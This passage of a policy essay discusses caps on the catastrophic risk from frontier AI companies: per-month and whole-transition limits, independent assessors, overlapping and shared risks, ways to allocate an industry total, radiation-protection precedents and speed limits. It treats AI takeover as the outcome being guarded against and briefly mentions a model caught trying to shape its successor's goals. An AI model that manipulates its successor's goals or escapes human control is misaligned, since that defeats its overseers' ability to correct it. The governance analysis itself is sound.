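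The group also expects the early months to be safer than the late ones, and would therefore set the monthly maximum above 1%. That maximum alone would not keep the average low. If it were 3% and three companies used it every month for 18 months, the total risk would be 81%, higher than the 75% in the example with no cap. A monthly maximum therefore needs to be combined with a limit for the whole transition.

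The AI Futures Project calls its own threshold of 1% a month for each company "enormously high" and contrasts it with aviation's threshold of one in a billion per flight-hour. The project's threshold is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, and the catastrophe is the permanent loss of human control rather than the loss of an aircraft.

### How the assessors would work

The government would appoint several assessors and give them the same access as a company employee. Each would forecast a company's risk over a stated future period, since nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards. The government would take a weighted average of the forecasts, using the same weights for every company, so that no company could benefit from a lenient assessor's forecast counting for more.

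Unlike a limit on computing power, a cap on risk rewards anything that makes a company safer. The AI Futures Project gives the example of an AI design that is ten times less efficient but easier to control. Under a cap on risk, companies would have a reason to agree to use it, because it would lower all their risk estimates. A company that caught a model trying to shape its successor's goals would have a reason to withdraw that model, not just to slow down.

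The assessors would first have to agree on the event they were forecasting. A takeover could count as irreversible when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data centre, or only after a billion people have died. The group prefers an early marker, because governments may have lost the power to intervene by the time a late one is reached, but it admits that early markers are vague. If one company's assessors used the early marker and another's used the late one, their figures could not be meaningfully added together.

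A monthly forecast can also miss slow damage. A company could keep its own risk low this month while thieves copied its model or rivals learned from its outputs. It would also have little reason to fund safety research that might take years to produce results.

### What happens to the cap in a model

Gan's paper on agreements between rival countries uses the 40%, like the 75%, as an illustrative input. It attaches the 40% to an experiment, a 12-month pause in which safety research continues but computing power stops growing. Gan assumed this link, and the AI Futures Project gave no such mechanism.

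When Gan applies a monthly risk ceiling instead, the leading country's own risk falls only from 75% to 65%. The leader slows just enough to stay at the ceiling, so it presumably spends many extra months near that level of risk.

The order of the work can matter more than the risk ceiling. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a lab that first puts all its computing into safety research, then follows its original development path. Computing power has grown in the meantime, so the lab can follow that path with a smaller share of its computing and use more for safety research. The risk over the transition is 8% even if safety research is only just productive enough to guarantee that the plan works. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

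Nobody knows how productive safety research is, though. In the model, if researchers learned nothing, the most capable system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so they have to halve the danger nearly six times. Even with all computing devoted to safety, that takes at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were half as productive as Gan's fitted value, no plan could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

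The total should include foreign companies as well. In Gan's model of two countries, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both race and 97% if only the leader adopts the monthly ceiling. The ceiling slows the leader late in the transition, when the systems are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up even though its safety research is weaker. The follower's contribution to the total risk grows from 13 percentage points to 47.

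This result depends on assuming that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes the transition. If the follower's risk continues until it finishes too, the figure is 99% with or without the ceiling. Gan also fixes the follower's behaviour in advance, so the follower can't respond to the leader's restraint. The AI Futures Project would tighten the cap if China regulated and loosen it if China accelerated. The permitted risk would then depend on what a competitor does, which brings the problems of a moving baseline.

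### When the companies' risks don't simply add

The formula assumes that the companies' risks are independent. This can be far off, as an example from an online argument about marginal risk shows. Each of several developers has an 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone, and any such system has a 90% chance of being unsafe. The outcome depends on the first system built, because a safe one would prevent unsafe ones from appearing later and an unsafe one would kill everyone.

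| Developers | Chance that anyone builds the system | Chance of catastrophe | Formula for independent risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72% |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 97.8% |

The third developer adds only 2.9 percentage points to the total risk, although it would pose a 72% risk alone. Any of the three could therefore say truthfully that leaving the race would barely help. Their marginal contributions sum to less than 9 points, so all three could meet a cap on marginal contributions while the total risk is 89%. This overlap matters only because the risks are so large, and it would be negligible for limits near 1 in 10,000.

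Companies that rely on the same safety method can fail together, just as one company's models can. If each of three companies has a 10% chance of failure, the total is 27% when their methods are unrelated and 10% when they share one. But assessors can miss a shared flaw. Suppose they use the same tests and estimate each company's risk at 1% a month, but there is a 10% chance that the tests miss a flaw and every company's true risk is 20% a month. The total risk from three companies over 18 months would then be about 48% instead of 42%. Averaging estimates from more assessors would not help if they all relied on the same tests.

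The total can also be higher than the formula gives. Williams and colleagues point out that people could combine two models with slightly different abilities to do more harm than they could with either alone. For example, suppose an attack has two steps, each with a 2% chance of success without AI. One company's model raises the first step to 50%, and another's raises the second step to 50%. Each company would calculate that its model gives an attacker a 1% chance overall, but an attacker with both models has a 25% chance.

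### How companies can overrun each unit

A limit per model encourages companies to split a large release into smaller ones. If each model may add 0.1 percentage points of risk and a company wants to release one that would add 0.3, it can release three updates in a row, each of which truly meets the limit. The regulator can prevent this by measuring every update against the last version that had a full assessment, but it then has to decide when a company may start the count again from zero.

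A limit on each company's risk lets the total grow as companies enter the market. A company could also move a risky project into a subsidiary to get a second allowance. A regulator can treat firms under common ownership as one, but the total can still grow as independent companies enter.

Newcomers may also change how existing companies behave. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the danger. To isolate this effect, the model assumes that when all labs move at a given speed, the industry's total risk is the same however many labs there are. The chance of catastrophe in the model still rises with the number of labs.

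| Labs racing | Share of computing spent on advancing capabilities | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% (the maximum in the model) | 81% |

With more labs, each one takes into account a smaller share of the danger that its own speed creates, and has more rivals to win the prize from. Because Gan chose the strength of the competition so that three labs would spend 50%, the table illustrates the mechanism and doesn't predict real behaviour.

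A yearly limit can fail if the transition is fast. In Gan's full-speed scenario, a company that reported at the end of the first year would be only about 29% of the way from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. It would finish six months later, before its next report. A yearly limit also lets a company use its whole allowance at once. A company with a yearly limit equivalent to 1% a month could take the whole 11% in its last and most dangerous month.

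A monthly limit has the opposite weakness, because a slower transition lasts more months and so allows more total risk. Setting limits for both periods would cover both cases. In the AI Futures Project's example, that could mean no more than 3% risk for any company in any month and no more than 40% for all companies over the whole transition. Meeting the second limit would require deciding how to divide it among the companies.

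### Four ways to divide an industry total

Suppose a regulator limits three companies to a total risk of 6 in 10,000 a year. Without a limit, A's risk would be 6 in 10,000, B's 4 and C's 2. Each reduction of 1 in 10,000 costs A $10 million, B $40 million and C $100 million, and any company can reduce its risk to zero at that rate. A has 60% of the industry's computing power, B 30% and C 10%. The table shows the risk each company has left, in units of 1 in 10,000.

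| Method | A | B | C | Cost to the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2 | 2 | 2 | $120 million |
| Shares by computing power | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 | $252 million |
| Tradable allowances | 0 | 4 | 2 | $60 million |
| First come, first served, A applies first | 6 | 0 | 0 | $360 million |
| First come, first served, A applies last | 0 | 4 | 2 | $60 million |

Every row adds up to 6, so people outside the companies face the same total risk.

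Giving each company an equal share of the total allowed risk is simple and doesn't reward a company for being big. But a company can get a second share by splitting in two, and the regulator has to recalculate every share when a company enters. A company that serves a billion people also gets the same share as one that serves a million, although its benefits may be far greater.

Setting shares by size fixes that, but it gives the largest allowance to the company that is already ahead. If size means computing power, a company can get a larger allowance by buying more chips, which is an odd incentive for a safety rule to create.

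Under first come, first served, the cost depends entirely on who applies first. The method also gives a company that expects the allowance to run out a reason to release a model early, perhaps before it has finished testing. Launch regulators considered the same method for falling satellites, but a satellite operator that rushes its application does not make its satellites more dangerous.

Tradable allowances are cheapest because the company that can reduce risk at the lowest cost makes all the reductions and sells its spare allowance to the others. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar flexibility inside a single company, which gets a "risk budget" and chooses whichever safeguards meet it. Trading extends that choice across the industry, and a newcomer can enter by buying allowances without raising the total. Because a catastrophe would reach everyone, there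 is little force in the objection that trading could concentrate harm in one neighbourhood, as pollution markets sometimes do.

However, trading depends heavily on accurate estimates. If C persuaded the assessors that its risk was 1 when it was really 2, it could sell its apparently spare allowance to B. B would use it, and the true total would be 7. With fixed equal shares, the underestimate would have made no difference, because C's real risk fits within its share. Penalties are also weak, because a company that causes human extinction can't be fined afterwards.

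Caputo and colleagues think mandatory safeguards might be better than a flexible budget while the science is immature and regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against risk. These are also reasons to prefer fixed shares over trading for now. Equal shares seem the least bad starting point for a handful of developers, with part of the total held back for new developers and for risks not assigned to any company.

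### Radiation protection as a precedent

Radiation protection already limits the total dose from many operators by giving each one a share of it. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose advice most national rules follow, recommends that a member of the public receive no more than 1 millisievert a year from all regulated sources combined. The millisievert is a unit of radiation dose weighted by the harm it does. The limit excludes medical treatment and natural background radiation, which gives the average person about 2.4 millisieverts a year.

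No operator can guarantee that total, because it doesn't control the others. The ICRP therefore recommends a separate "dose constraint" for each source, set below the 1 millisievert limit. For radioactive waste disposal, the constraint is at most 0.3 millisieverts. Britain applies 0.3 to a new source of discharges and 0.5 to a whole site. Operators must then reduce doses further where reasonable.

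The ICRP puts the risk of fatal cancer at roughly 5% per sievert, so a dose of 1 millisievert carries a risk of about 1 in 20,000 and a dose of 0.3 about 1 in 67,000. Someone exposed to the maximum from three new sources would receive 0.9 millisieverts, and a fourth would bring the dose to 1.2, above the limit of 1. Regulators can accept a constraint of 0.3 millisieverts per source because very few people live close enough to several large sources to get the maximum from each.

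Every AI company could harm everyone on Earth, so if each were allowed 30% of the total risk, there would be room for only three companies. With five developers, each could have at most 20%, and less if the regulator kept a reserve. The rest of the structure applies well to AI. The public total comes first, and the regulator then gives each source a fraction that it can manage by itself, allowing for the other sources.

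The ICRP's limits for radiation workers also combine two periods. A worker's dose may average at most 20 millisieverts a year over five years and may not exceed 50 in any single year. The average limits the accumulated risk, and the yearly maximum prevents a worker from receiving the whole five-year dose at once.

Inspectors can measure radioactivity in air, milk and fish near a nuclear site and estimate the dose from all sources without asking any operator for its own figure. AI risk can't be measured this way, so a regulator would have to add up forecasts of each company's risk.

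### Who could measure the total

Caputo and colleagues wrote their memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative after a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. They observe that discussion tends to focus on each company's own process, although "society is accepting risk from all companies collectively". Working out the total is hard because it requires knowing how much each system contributes and how systems might interact to cause harm that no company foresaw.

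The memo suggests that governments survey malicious groups, and that bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute give companies information about threats. An official estimate of attempts, as suggested earlier for biological attacks, would also make the companies' figures consistent enough to add together. The memo says that governments and public deliberation should determine how much risk is acceptable, and warns that companies may capture the bodies that oversee them.

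A national institute could therefore calculate the total, but it would need a risk figure for each company. The AI Futures Project notes that METR's existing risk report on several companies contains no quantitative estimates, which a cap would require. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, commits each company to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. According to Gan, the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish audit results. The five AI developers could therefore all pass their audits without anyone outside the companies learning their total risk.

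An American institute would also see only American companies. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines for automated AI research and on technical means to verify what companies do. This would start to give the countries a shared method, but they would still lack a shared total.

### Limiting the speed instead

If nobody can measure the total well, a regulator might limit how quickly it can change. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator and a company that both learn about a new technology by scaling it up, which may be irreversible, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. The company may know more than the regulator, and may gain more than society does from success or suffer less from failure.

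In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator caps how far the company can scale the technology in each period and moves the cap as evidence comes in. Below the cap, the company pays no tax and chooses its own pace. They prove that this rule gives society the best worst-case outcome, whatever the company has privately learned. If a company that is more willing than society to take risks goes slower than the cap allows, its reason for doing so would matter even more to society, so the regulator loses nothing by letting it slow down. It is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never later want to replace.

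The limit applies to the scale of the technology, such as how widely a company deploys it, and the proof covers a single company. Several companies' speed limits add up just as their risk limits do. If ten companies each raise the industry's risk by 1% of its current level every month, that risk grows by about 10.5% a month and more than triples in a year. To control the total, the regulator would have to limit the industry's combined rate and divide that limit among the companies too.

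A speed limit would still help in the fast transition, when a yearly cap fails. It would stop a company from using a year's allowance in one month and give assessors time to notice a change. It is also easier to check than a risk ceiling. In Gan's comparison of rules for pacing AI, a limit on how companies use computing power requires inspectors to classify that use, while a risk ceiling requires them to observe the danger itself.

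Slower development reduces the total risk only if people use the extra time to make AI safer. In Gan's model, if safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down from any speed would increase the risk, because dangerous systems would be in use for longer before the transition ended. A company that slows down alone also reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. When one of Gan's three labs cuts its research to the level that would be best for all of them, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If a common rule binds all three, it falls to 6%.

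The White House accord sets no limit on speed. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where a limit should be, who should decide it and how to enforce it. A regulator that based a speed limit on risk would again have to rely on the assessors' forecasts, but it could at least correct the limit as evidence arrived, which it can't do after a catastrophe.
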